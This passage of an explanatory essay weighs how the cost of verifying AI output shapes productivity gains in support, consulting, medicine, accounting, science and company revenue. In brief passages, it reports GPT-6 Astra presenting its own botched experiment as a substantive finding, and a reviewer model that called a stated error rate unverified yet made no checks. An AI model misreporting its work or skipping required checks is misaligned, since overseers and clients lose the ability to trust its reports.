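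Using models with different designs doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models, which can reason before they answer, with "decision models", which only return a probability for each permitted answer. The language models repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Sending doubtful cases from a decision model to a language model saved a lot of money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Here too, the models may partly have been applying a stricter standard than the human raters.

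Using a reviewer model from the same company is probably worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, especially related ones, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

A reviewer can check work better when it can consult the original records. Lijo had a Claude model review short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, after putting a wrong figure into some of them. The reviewer could look up the line behind each figure, one at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours. Checking all nine figures was therefore worthwhile when more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

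In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer model so, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When he told it that only 3% were wrong, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of them. By the time values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

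The reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it opened a line that exposed the error. All 16 failures came from lines it never opened. Its arithmetic was reasonable, because checking everything would not have been worthwhile if the true error rate had been 3%. Firms should require the lookups, or measure the drafter's error rate before telling the reviewer what it is.

The experiment used one reviewer model, planted errors and costs written into the instructions, so it provides no direct evidence about people. Review was wasted in one case, where a cheap model's drafts plus a review cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the brief alone, and neither approach let a mistake through.

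### Cunningham's forecast

In *LLM verification* (December 2025), the economist Tom Cunningham predicts that people will increasingly produce documents that machines have verified. A document would come with a checklist of claims, such as that its facts are accurate, its argument is consistent and its central idea is new, with a tick from Claude, Gemini and GPT beside each one. Mathematicians already do something similar with Lean, and programmers with tests. Cunningham expects the practice to spread as models get better at judging correctness, and he suggests asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it. His examples include a tax return that satisfies each of the tax authority's rules, a legal memo with accurate citations and an insurance claim that answers all the relevant questions.

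These examples are much easier to check than the items on his sample checklist. A program can test many tax rules once it has the right figures, and a model can compare a claim form with a list of questions. But a model would have to establish that nobody has published an idea in order to tick "central idea is novel", which is as hard as finding an authority that a legal brief has left out.

Approval from three models is also weaker evidence than it appears, because at the average correlation Kohli found, they count as about 1.7 independent votes. To check a factual claim, a reader would do better with one model that had opened the source than with three that hadn't.

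Authors would also start writing to satisfy the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains against a list that mostly rewards including things, and a person who revises a document until every box is ticked is doing something similar. Readers could make this harder by checking the document with their own questions, which the author hasn't seen. That would take little effort if the sources are public, but an outsider can't check an insurance claim against files that only the insurer holds.

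Cunningham also argues that readers often judge a document's quality and polish together, because in the past better work usually looked better too. If models make polish easy to produce, readers learn less from appearance and the author's reputation matters more. Reputation matters less if models make quality easy to check, because an unknown author can then prove that a result is good. He expects reputation to lose importance where human judgement settles the question, and to gain importance where the answer lies in the world and is hard to find. A stranger might then be able to rely on the ticks on a tax return, but the buyer of a merger agreement would still want to know who drafted it and who will be responsible if a clause fails.

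## Measured gains and losses outside software

If checking took nearly as long as doing the work, people outside software would be no faster with a model than without one, unless they skipped the checking and let more mistakes through. Researchers have tested this by timing people in customer support, consulting, medicine and other fields. A worker who doesn't check also looks fast, so Lijo compares published studies on time and quality together. A tool is worth using if it makes people faster without making their work worse, and not worth using if it makes them slower without making their work better. The cost of a mistake matters only when a tool makes people faster but their work worse, or slower but their work better.

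Most of the best-known studies used models that are now two to five years old, so the gains they measured are a poor guide to today's tools. They are more useful for understanding how people behave when they have to accept or reject a draft, which several newer studies also examine.

### Customer support

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a company that sells software to other businesses. An assistant built on an early OpenAI model suggested replies during each chat, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them. Teams got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

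In the first version of the study, agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. Less-skilled agents resolved about 30% more, and the quality of their work rose. The most skilled agents gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that, on average, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, adds that customers' attitudes improved and fewer agents left their jobs.

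So the people least able to judge a suggestion gained the most from it. This complicates premise 4, which compares checking a draft with doing the job competently by hand, because a new agent can't do that yet. The evidence suggests the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, and a suggestion from a good colleague helps a beginner even if the beginner checks it badly.

Checking is also unusually quick here. The agent reads a sentence or two, the customer tries the fix, and both soon know whether it worked. A wrong suggestion usually adds a few minutes to the chat.

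*Generative AI in Action* reports a newer field experiment in customer service at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. It found signs that AI can disrupt how top-performing agents work. A likely reason is that experts who already know the answer lose time reading the AI's suggestion.

### Professional writing

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang recruited about 450 marketers, grant writers, managers and other professionals, and gave each two short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email to colleagues. Half the participants could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT cut the time by 40% and raised the grades by 18%, and the weaker writers gained most.

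About two thirds of the participants with ChatGPT said they submitted its text without editing it. Checking therefore took almost no time in this trial, and the graders didn't mind. But the tasks were self-contained, and nobody was going to publish the press release, so a wrong date or price in it would have harmed no one. People working without ChatGPT needed about 27 minutes, and using it saved about eleven. If the model had supplied eight facts in a real press release that the writer had to look up, at a minute each, checking them would have used up most of that saving.

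The trial is good evidence that models speed up the writing itself, but it doesn't show what happens when someone is accountable for the content.

### Consultants and the task that defeated GPT-4

Academics including Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Ethan Mollick ran the consulting study with Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with access to GPT-4, or with access to GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts.

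Some of the consultants worked on tasks that suited the model, such as coming up with ideas for a new shoe and planning how to market it. With GPT-4 they were 25.1% faster, and graders scored their work 30% to 34% higher. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved the most.

Other consultants got a task that looked like ordinary consulting work, but the researchers had chosen it because GPT-4 would handle it badly. Unlike the shoe task, it had a right answer. The consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands to back, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. The spreadsheet alone seemed to be enough to decide, and only a careful reading of the interviews showed that it wasn't.

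| Group | Correct | Minutes taken | Minutes saved | Extra wrong answers per 100 | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | | | |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60.0% | 26.2 | 11.5 | 24.5 | 47 minutes |

GPT-4 saved the group with the overview 11.5 minutes per task but led to 0.245 more wrong recommendations per task. It was therefore worth using only if a consultant could find and undo a wrong recommendation in less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes. For the group without the overview, the limit was 6.8/0.139, or about 49 minutes. Both limits are only about 1.3 times as long as the whole task took by hand. If a wrong recommendation wasted one eight-hour day, the overview group would have saved 11.5 minutes per task and lost an average of 118.

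Dividing the time by the share of correct answers gives the average time per correct answer if someone could instantly spot every wrong answer and send the consultant back to start again. This comes to 44.6 minutes without AI, 43.8 with GPT-4, and 43.7 with GPT-4 and the overview. Even then, the model would have saved the firm only about a minute per correct answer.

The prompting overview made people faster and less accurate. Over-trust would explain this, but Lijo points out that even people who know exactly how often the model is wrong will check little if mistakes don't matter to them, and a wrong answer in an experiment matters very little. The published data can't separate these explanations, but a trial that varied the consequences of mistakes, or told people the model's error rate, could.

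The graders also rated the recommendations written with AI as better argued, including those that reached the wrong conclusion, so a manager might not catch the bad ones by reading them.

A current model could probably do the brand task. Mollick writes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that people do on a computer, and calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in some areas. In 2023 the consultants couldn't tell by looking at a task whether the model would do it well. Better models fail at fewer tasks, but their improvement doesn't make it easier to tell which tasks those are.

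A 2025 trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, run by some of the same researchers, involved 776 employees who developed ideas for new products. Individuals using AI took about a sixth less time than individuals working without it, and their proposals were about as good as those of two-person teams without AI. As with the shoes, the output was ideas, which can be dull or unworkable but not factually wrong. The company would also test any idea it liked long before spending much money on it.

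### Doctors' decisions

Ethan Goh and colleagues ran two trials of GPT-4 with American doctors, using written descriptions of cases. In the first, published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed the cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on the same cases than the doctors who didn't have it.

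The doctors could therefore have scored much higher by using the model's answers, but they mostly stayed with their own judgement. Verification failed here because the doctors apparently rejected correct answers, whereas in the consulting study it failed because the consultants accepted wrong ones.

In the second trial, published in 2025, 92 doctors decided what to do next for a patient, for example whether to stop a drug before an operation. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took 119 seconds longer per case (confidence interval 17 to 221). Both effects are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain.

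Lijo classes this as a trade-off, in which the doctors reasoned better but took longer. We can't calculate a break-even error cost from the trial, because it reports scores and not the share of wrong decisions. If the higher score meant one fewer wrong decision per hundred patients, the doctors would have spent a little over three extra hours (11,900 seconds) to prevent it. That would be little time to spend avoiding an error that could put someone in hospital.

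So a tool can create value outside software without saving time, and the argument about checking leaves out this kind of value. Here the doctor did the work and the model in effect checked it. The main weakness of both trials is that someone had already organized the patient's details into a written case. In a real clinic, much of the skill lies in finding out which details belong there.

### Doctors' notes

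Many hospitals now use "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the visit note for the doctor to correct and sign. This task should suit a language model very well, because the doctor was in the room and can check the draft against a conversation that has just ended.

The measured time savings from AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, are small. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than doctors without a scribe, while those using Microsoft's DAX saved no measurable time. Doctors occasionally found medically significant mistakes in the drafts.

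Kaiser Permanente's doctors in Northern California used AI scribes in about 2.5 million visits over a little more than a year and saved an estimated 16,000 hours of paperwork, or about 23 seconds per visit. Many doctors still like scribes because they can look at the patient instead of the screen, a real benefit that measurements of time saved don't capture.

Checking time probably isn't the only cause. A note takes only a few minutes to write, and doctors had already sped it up with templates and abbreviations, so reading and correcting a draft uses up most of the time it could save. If a four-minute note takes three minutes to check, even a perfect draft saves only one minute.

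### Accounting

Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, accounting researchers at Stanford and MIT, surveyed 277 accountants and studied the records of 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. They spent about 8.5% less of their time on routine data entry and more on talking to clients and checking quality. Firms closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers became about 12% more detailed.

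Accountants and firms chose whether to use the software, and those who did may have been better organised or growing faster anyway. The 55% in particular comes from comparing users with non-users, and software for sorting transactions is unlikely to have caused all of it. But firms using the software closed their books faster and also kept fuller ledgers, so they don't seem to have got faster by doing sloppier work.

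Bookkeeping is easier to check than most office work. A ledger has to balance and match the bank statement, and a program can confirm both. These checks miss a correct amount in the wrong category, such as a laptop entered as office supplies. The software shows a confidence level for each category, and the accountant decides which entries to review.

Experienced accountants gained more from this arrangement because they stepped in where the software's confidence was low, while less experienced ones were more likely to let doubtful entries stand. In customer support, beginners gained the most. The support tool supplies the good reply an agent needs, but an accountant using this software has to recognise bad entries, which takes experience that beginners lack.

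### Office assistants in companies and government

The largest office trial so far tested Microsoft's Copilot, a language model built into email, documents and meetings. Researchers from Microsoft and Harvard gave it to a random subset of 7,137 workers at 66 companies for six months and measured the results from the software's records. In the second half of the trial, workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in how much other work people did or in the mix of their tasks.

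In late 2024 the British government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is close to the email saving of two hours a week, or 24 minutes per working day. The agreement is reassuring but partly luck, since the civil servants were estimating the time saved across all their work, not just email. People are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial with software developers showed.

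A smaller British evaluation, at the Department for Business and Trade, also looked at quality. Staff with Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails a little faster and a little better than staff without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and would have needed correcting. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made it more productive.

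These results fit the idea that checking matters. People can quickly judge a summary of a document they have open or an email about a subject they know, but a spreadsheet formula can refer to the wrong column and still return a believable number. However, the models behind Copilot were weak at spreadsheets in 2024, so a high error rate would explain the Excel result at least as well as slow checking. Current models are far better at spreadsheets, and a repeat of the evaluation might well find a gain.

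### Scientists

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists about their use of AI. Nearly half used it every day. They reported that it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. The time saved is self-reported, and Google, which employs several of the study's researchers, sells one of the tools. Even half that saving would be about a tenth of a normal working week.

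Nearly half of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. They also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output and a shift towards safer questions. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that AI has sped up the early stages of research and moved the bottleneck to experiments and validation. Scientific American covered the study in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026).

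Suppose a laboratory can test four hypotheses a month and its members think of ten. The backlog grows by six a month. If AI helps them think of twenty, the laboratory still tests four and the backlog grows by sixteen. The extra ideas have value only if the four the laboratory picks from twenty are better than the four it would have picked from ten, and someone has to judge that before running any experiments. An untested hypothesis is close to the worst case for verification, because a biologist cannot learn from rereading it whether a protein binds to a drug.

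Besides the survey, the study drew on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and on more than 2,600 specialised models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. Scientists used language models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations. In Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu says that the tasks AI may not yet do well still limit discovery.

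OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of requests, scientists came back to ask for an explanation, a check or a revision. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

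A sensible checker would do this, since mistakes are more likely on difficult requests. But the numbers don't measure how much checking the scientists did. A chemist can compare an answer with a textbook without leaving any trace in the chat, and asking ChatGPT "are you sure?" doesn't verify the answer.

### Whole paid projects

The trials above measure people who use a model for part of their work. Other tests measure whether an agent can do the whole job well enough that someone would accept the result.

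*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in 23 fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files that came with it and the freelancer's finished work. People compare the AI agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work passes.

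In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 succeeded on four (1.7%). Among the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that ended after a few seconds. The agents succeeded mostly at editing sound, making images, writing short reports and collecting data from websites.

The average project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours. An agent that succeeds on one project in forty therefore saves the client at most about 43 minutes per project on average, and the client gains only if writing the brief and inspecting the work take less time than that. Most clients would have been better off not using the agent. This had little to do with the difficulty of checking, because the work was obviously bad. Anyone can see in seconds, for example, that an animation stops too soon.

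These scores come from models that are now several generations old. Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work is a better guide to the newest ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each got eleven tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research on data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background information a new employee would receive. It had one attempt and no help.

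Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65%, the leading models' average, still means a failed task. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those products if an employee had handed it in. The score also doesn't mean that the job is two thirds done, since the models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. In general, the models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that called for judgement.

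One failure shows how much work checking can take. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. In its report, it presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the report would have had no reason to doubt it. Finding the mistake meant going back to the raw runs and working out why so many were empty, which is a good part of the work of repeating the experiment.

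In the same test, Claude Fable 5.1 made another mistake that was easy to catch. It had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart so crowded with information that a designer would reject it at once.

Epoch also dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably on the first try most of the time. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. In February, an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own tasks and AI failed all of them, so AI is improving quickly. But even the newest models in Hong's November round fell short of the standard for an employee.

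Hong and colleagues think this explains why AI's economic effect lags behind its test scores. As long as a model's work falls short, somebody must read all of it and fix the errors, so the savings are modest. Once a model does a task well enough nearly every time, the firm can hand over the whole task, and the savings jump. On that view, the gains outside software will arrive one task at a time.

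### Do the gains follow the ease of checking?

The table orders the fields roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The order and the error costs are judgements, and the measures differ from row to row, so the table can show a pattern but not how strong it is.

| Work | How someone checks it | Cost of a missed error | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support replies | Agent reads a sentence or two, and the customer tries the fix | Low | About 14% more issues per hour, 30% for less-skilled agents |
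| Emails and short texts | The sender reads them | Usually low | 40% less time in a trial, two hours less email a week in offices |
| Doctors' notes | The doctor remembers the visit | High | No measurable saving with one product, 9.5% less time with another |
| Bookkeeping | Programs check totals, and people check doubtful entries | Medium | Monthly accounts close 7.5 days sooner (not a randomised trial) |
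| Software | Programs run tests, and people judge the rest | Low to very high | Experts 19% slower in early 2025, probably faster since |
| Product and marketing ideas | Colleagues judge them, and the market later tests them | Low at first | About a sixth to a quarter less time, with better or equal quality |
| Legal tasks | A lawyer reads the cases and repeats the search | High | 50% to 130% more productive in five of six student tasks |
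| Business recommendations | Somebody redoes the analysis | High | 18% to 30% less time, 14 to 25 more wrong answers per 100 |
| Patient-care decisions | The doctor's own judgement, then the patient's progress | Very high | Two minutes slower per case, with better decisions |
| Scientific hypotheses | An experiment | Varies | Nearly seven hours a week saved by the scientists' own account, with a growing backlog |

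The results at the two ends of the table fit the argument about checking. Support agents and people writing short texts worked faster, and the quality of their work stayed about the same or improved. Consultants on the brand task worked faster only by making more mistakes, doctors took longer to decide on treatment, and scientists sped up the work they do before testing.

The results in the middle don't fit the pattern of larger time savings where work is easier to check. Notes are among the easiest work to check, but they produced some of the smallest savings because there was little time to save. Legal tasks are hard to check and produced some of the largest savings, although the students in that trial didn't have to sign their work. Software has the best automatic checks in the table, yet expert developers took longer when they used early-2025 tools.

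Three other factors seem to matter about as much as the ease of checking. The first is how often the model is right. GPT-4 was good at shoe ideas and bad at the brand case, so it helped consultants at the same firm with one task and hurt their work on the other. The second is how long the job takes by hand, since an hour of review can still save time on a seven-hour report but not on a four-minute note. The third is how skilled the person is without help. A suggestion that helps a beginner in a call centre would only slow down the best agent.

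The Remote Labor Index is the clearest exception, because agents failed at nearly all of its projects even though a client can judge most of the products far more quickly than a lawyer can judge a brief. Easy checking lets people reject bad work quickly, but they save time only if the model also produces good work.

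## Company results, spending and national productivity

A firm gains from faster work only if it turns the time saved into more output or lower costs, and a country gains only if many firms do so. Improvements like the 14% rise in issues resolved per hour by support agents should eventually show up in payrolls, company accounts or national statistics, but so far there is little sign of them. Slow checking could explain this, but so could several other things.

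### Danish payroll records

The most careful test comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should help most, including accountants, lawyers, teachers, journalists, office clerks and software developers. The national statistics office ran the survey with them, so they could match each answer to the person's monthly pay, hours and job. They then compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT arrived for chatbot users and for similar people who didn't use chatbots.

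The estimated effects on pay and hours centre on zero and rule out an average effect of more than 2%. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, and neither did people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots employed about as many people as before and paid them about as much in total. Fewer young people were working in the exposed occupations, as in the United States, but employers that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline.

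The workers did report saving time. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, put the average saving at 3%, a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. Pay did not rise in line with the time saved, since both versions rule out a 3% increase. The earlier version ruled out any increase above 1%, so at most about a third of the saving reached workers as pay. The newer version's limit is 2%, which allows up to two thirds.

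Pay is only part of economic value, and employers could have kept the gain. The two economists couldn't test this because their data on company finances ended in 2022. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, which could raise a firm's output without changing anyone's pay or hours. But some of these tasks, such as reviewing chatbot output, exist only because of the chatbots. If a lawyer saves an hour on drafting but spends it checking other people's AI drafts, the firm may gain very little.

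Chatbot use also varied widely between workplaces, which averages don't show. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 7% of workers used them daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own versions and trained people, 28% did, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. These employers may have had the work best suited to chatbots, so other firms might not get the same results by copying them.

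Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Among those who did, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than among other employed workers, but these users were too few to change the average noticeably. People often change occupation for better pay, so the faster growth can't all be attributed to chatbots.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) looks at the same question in the United States by comparing occupations in which AI became able to do more of the work with occupations that had similar workforces. Over three years it finds no significant difference in employment or unemployment. Average hourly pay rose by about 2%, but individual workers weren't earning more. The increase came from changes in who held the jobs and how many of the jobs were part-time.

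The Danish data stop in December 2024, when most people used chatbots to answer questions and draft text, so they can't show what agents have done since. They show that two years of heavy use did not change pay or hours for lawyers, accountants or software developers, even though developers had compilers and tests to check their work.

### What employees and executives report

More recent surveys also find small gains. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 British workers in 2026, and Artificial Lawyer published the results for finance, banking and insurance. In those industries, only 10% of staff saved more than five hours a week, a quarter saved more than two, and over a third used AI but saved no time.

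These shares imply that staff saved an average of at least 48 minutes a week, or 2% of a 40-hour week, since a tenth saved at least five hours and another 15% saved at least two. Typical savings within each group were presumably higher than the minimum, so the true average may be nearer 4%. That is in the same range as the Danish 3% from late 2024, even though the models had become far better in between. The occupations and questions differ, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

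According to the same survey, workers mainly use AI to search for information, summarise it and polish emails. People can check a polished email in seconds, but few spend much of their week polishing emails. The difficulty of checking AI's work may therefore explain the modest savings indirectly, if people hand over only small tasks they can check quickly. Artificial Lawyer's explanation is that firms "sprinkle" AI over old ways of working without redesigning them. The survey results fit either explanation.

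*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI will raise their firms' output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, raising productivity by 1.4%, according to Yotzov and colleagues. About half of the expected productivity gain therefore comes from higher output and half from lower employment. Employees at such firms, however, expect AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

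These answers are executives' impressions, and a small gain is hard to notice. If AI raised a firm's output per worker by half a percent over three years, a new competitor, a lost client or a change in exchange rates could move sales by ten times as much, and the executive could reasonably report no effect. When nine in ten executives report no impact, that rules out a transformation but not an average gain of half a percent.

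*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a smaller American survey of nearly 750 executives, found little evidence of a near-term fall in total employment. Large companies expected to cut jobs because of AI, while small ones expected modest growth. Routine clerical jobs were declining and demand for skilled technical staff was rising, which suggests that job losses might come first in clerical work. Clerical work is often the easiest office work to check, as the Bangladeshi land records showed, so we would expect this pattern if checking mattered. We would also expect it from earlier office software, which reduced clerical work for decades.

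### Firms that report gains

Some studies do find large gains at company level. The consultancy PwC compared companies by how much of their work AI could do (Mousicos, 2026, *Companies Most Exposed to AI Outpacing Others, Says Report*). Productivity in the most exposed sectors rose 34% between 2018 and 2025, compared with 24% in the least exposed. The headline figure of 163% is for a group of "super-star companies" among the most exposed fifth.

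Growth of 34% over seven years is 4.3% a year, and growth of 24% is 3.1%. The gap of a little over one percentage point a year would be a very large effect if language models had caused it. But more than half of the period had passed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and an exposed company is one whose work suits AI, whether or not it uses any. Sectors full of desk work may have been growing faster anyway. And if PwC picked its super-stars by their results, as the name suggests, AI isn't needed to explain their fast growth. The more exposed companies also added staff faster, by 52% compared with 36%, so they weren't simply replacing people.

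A survey by another consultancy, Bain, seems to point the other way. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Bain asked nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", with 40% of companies reporting cost savings below 10%. But a majority may then have saved 10% or more, which is a lot. Much depends on which costs the companies counted, since 10% of one department's costs may be less than 1% of the whole company's.

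Chen and Stratton's records of software firms are better evidence than either of these. In those firms, most of the extra code never became finished work. Nothing comparable exists for law firms or hospitals. The study of accounting firms comes closest, but those firms chose the software themselves.

### National productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes national output per hour of work every quarter. Nobody records which of those hours people worked with a language model, so economists have to infer how much AI contributed.

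A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of effect to look for. AI's contribution is approximately

share of working hours with AI × time saved in those hours × pass-through

Suppose people work 40% of all hours in jobs where they use a model, they save 3% of their working time, as the Danish workers reported, and half of the time saved goes into extra output. Output per hour then rises by 0.4 × 0.03 × 0.5, or 0.6%. Spread over the two years between ChatGPT's release and the Danish survey, that is 0.3 percentage points a year. Normal economic fluctuations easily hide a contribution of that size.

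If checking had taken up all the time saved, the contribution would have been zero. Official figures can't distinguish zero from 0.3 percentage points, so they are nearly useless for testing the argument at this stage. If workers saved 10% of their time, the same calculation would give one percentage point a year, which would be hard to miss if it lasted.

Forecasts differ by much more than this. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two from 2025. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years to the growth of total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra work and equipment don't explain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues are in between. They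 forecast a gain of 1.4% over three years, or a little under half a point a year, which is more than six times Acemoglu's limit. Part of that gap arises because their forecast is for output per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment.

Spending on AI equipment makes it hard to measure AI's effect on productivity from national figures. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Building a data centre counts as output in the year of construction, whether or not customers ever save time by using the software it runs. A strong year for American productivity could therefore reflect the building boom. It could also reflect firms shedding their least productive workers, or gains in factories that have nothing to do with language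 models.

Other effects lower the figures. When firms adopt a new general-purpose technology, they spend hours training staff and changing how work gets done. Those hours count in full, but the better organisation they produce doesn't count as output until later. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises afterwards. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Humlum and Vestergaard think their Danish results fit its early, flat part. They recall Robert Solow's 1987 complaint that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

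The J-curve is a good reason not to read too much into flat numbers, but it is also an easy excuse, because in the first few years it predicts the same results as a technology that doesn't work. If the J-curve is right, firms that adopted early and invested heavily should later pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. In Denmark they hadn't done so by the end of 2024, at least in the number of people they employed and what they paid them.

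### What Anthropic's customers buy

Spending data is more up to date than any of these surveys. Customers decide every month whether to keep paying, and they have private information about whether a tool helps them. Spending also prompted Patel's original question about why coding dominated.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced run-rate revenue of $14 billion, including over $2.5 billion from its coding agent, Claude Code. Run-rate revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current pace of sales. Claude Code therefore accounted for about 18% of the total, which doesn't seem like a dominant share.

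But that share leaves out most of the ways programmers pay Anthropic. The company describes its API, Claude Code and its office product as separate places for a business to start. If a company sells a code editor that sends programmers' requests to Claude through the API, Anthropic books the payment as API revenue, although it is all for coding. It does the same with payments from a bank whose engineers have built their own coding agent on the API. A subscription doesn't count towards Claude Code either when a developer uses it to paste a broken function into the ordinary chat window.

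So 18% is close to a minimum for coding's share. It could be slightly too high, because some people use Claude Code for work other than software. But if half of the other $11.5 billion also paid for coding, the share would be 59%. Patel's claim that coding dominates is plausible, but Anthropic's product lines aren't enough to prove it.

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares on the stock market, splits revenue by how customers pay. According to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, customers who pay by usage brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of the year and subscriptions brought in $3.2 billion. Either category can include coding or other uses, so this split doesn't show how much revenue came from outside coding.

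The prospectus gives some indirect evidence about coding. In the third quarter, users of Anthropic's business product who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much. A company with 95 office workers spending $75 each and five heavy coders spending $1,500 each would pay $7,125 a month for the office workers and $7,500 for the coders. The five coders would account for more than half of the bill.

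Other uses also show signs of demand. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can read files and operate other programs, came out in January 2026. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, its adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". Adoption measures users rather than revenue, though, and Cowork started with a much larger base of existing customers than Claude Code had. Anthropic also lists finance, sales, cybersecurity and scientific research as growing kinds of work, but gives no revenue figures for any of them.

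Model makers' accounts are a poor measure of sales of legal or medical AI. A law firm usually buys a research product from a specialist company, which pays a model maker to use its model. If the firm pays $200 a month per lawyer and the specialist passes on $30, only the $30 appears in the model maker's revenue. The rest pays for the legal database, the software around the model and, in good products, tools that make the model's answers easier to check. Companies that sell coding tools also keep a margin, but a programmer can buy Claude Code directly from Anthropic, which then receives the whole price.

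Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is a rate of $68 billion a year, nearly five times the rate in February, so the 18% figure may be well out of date.

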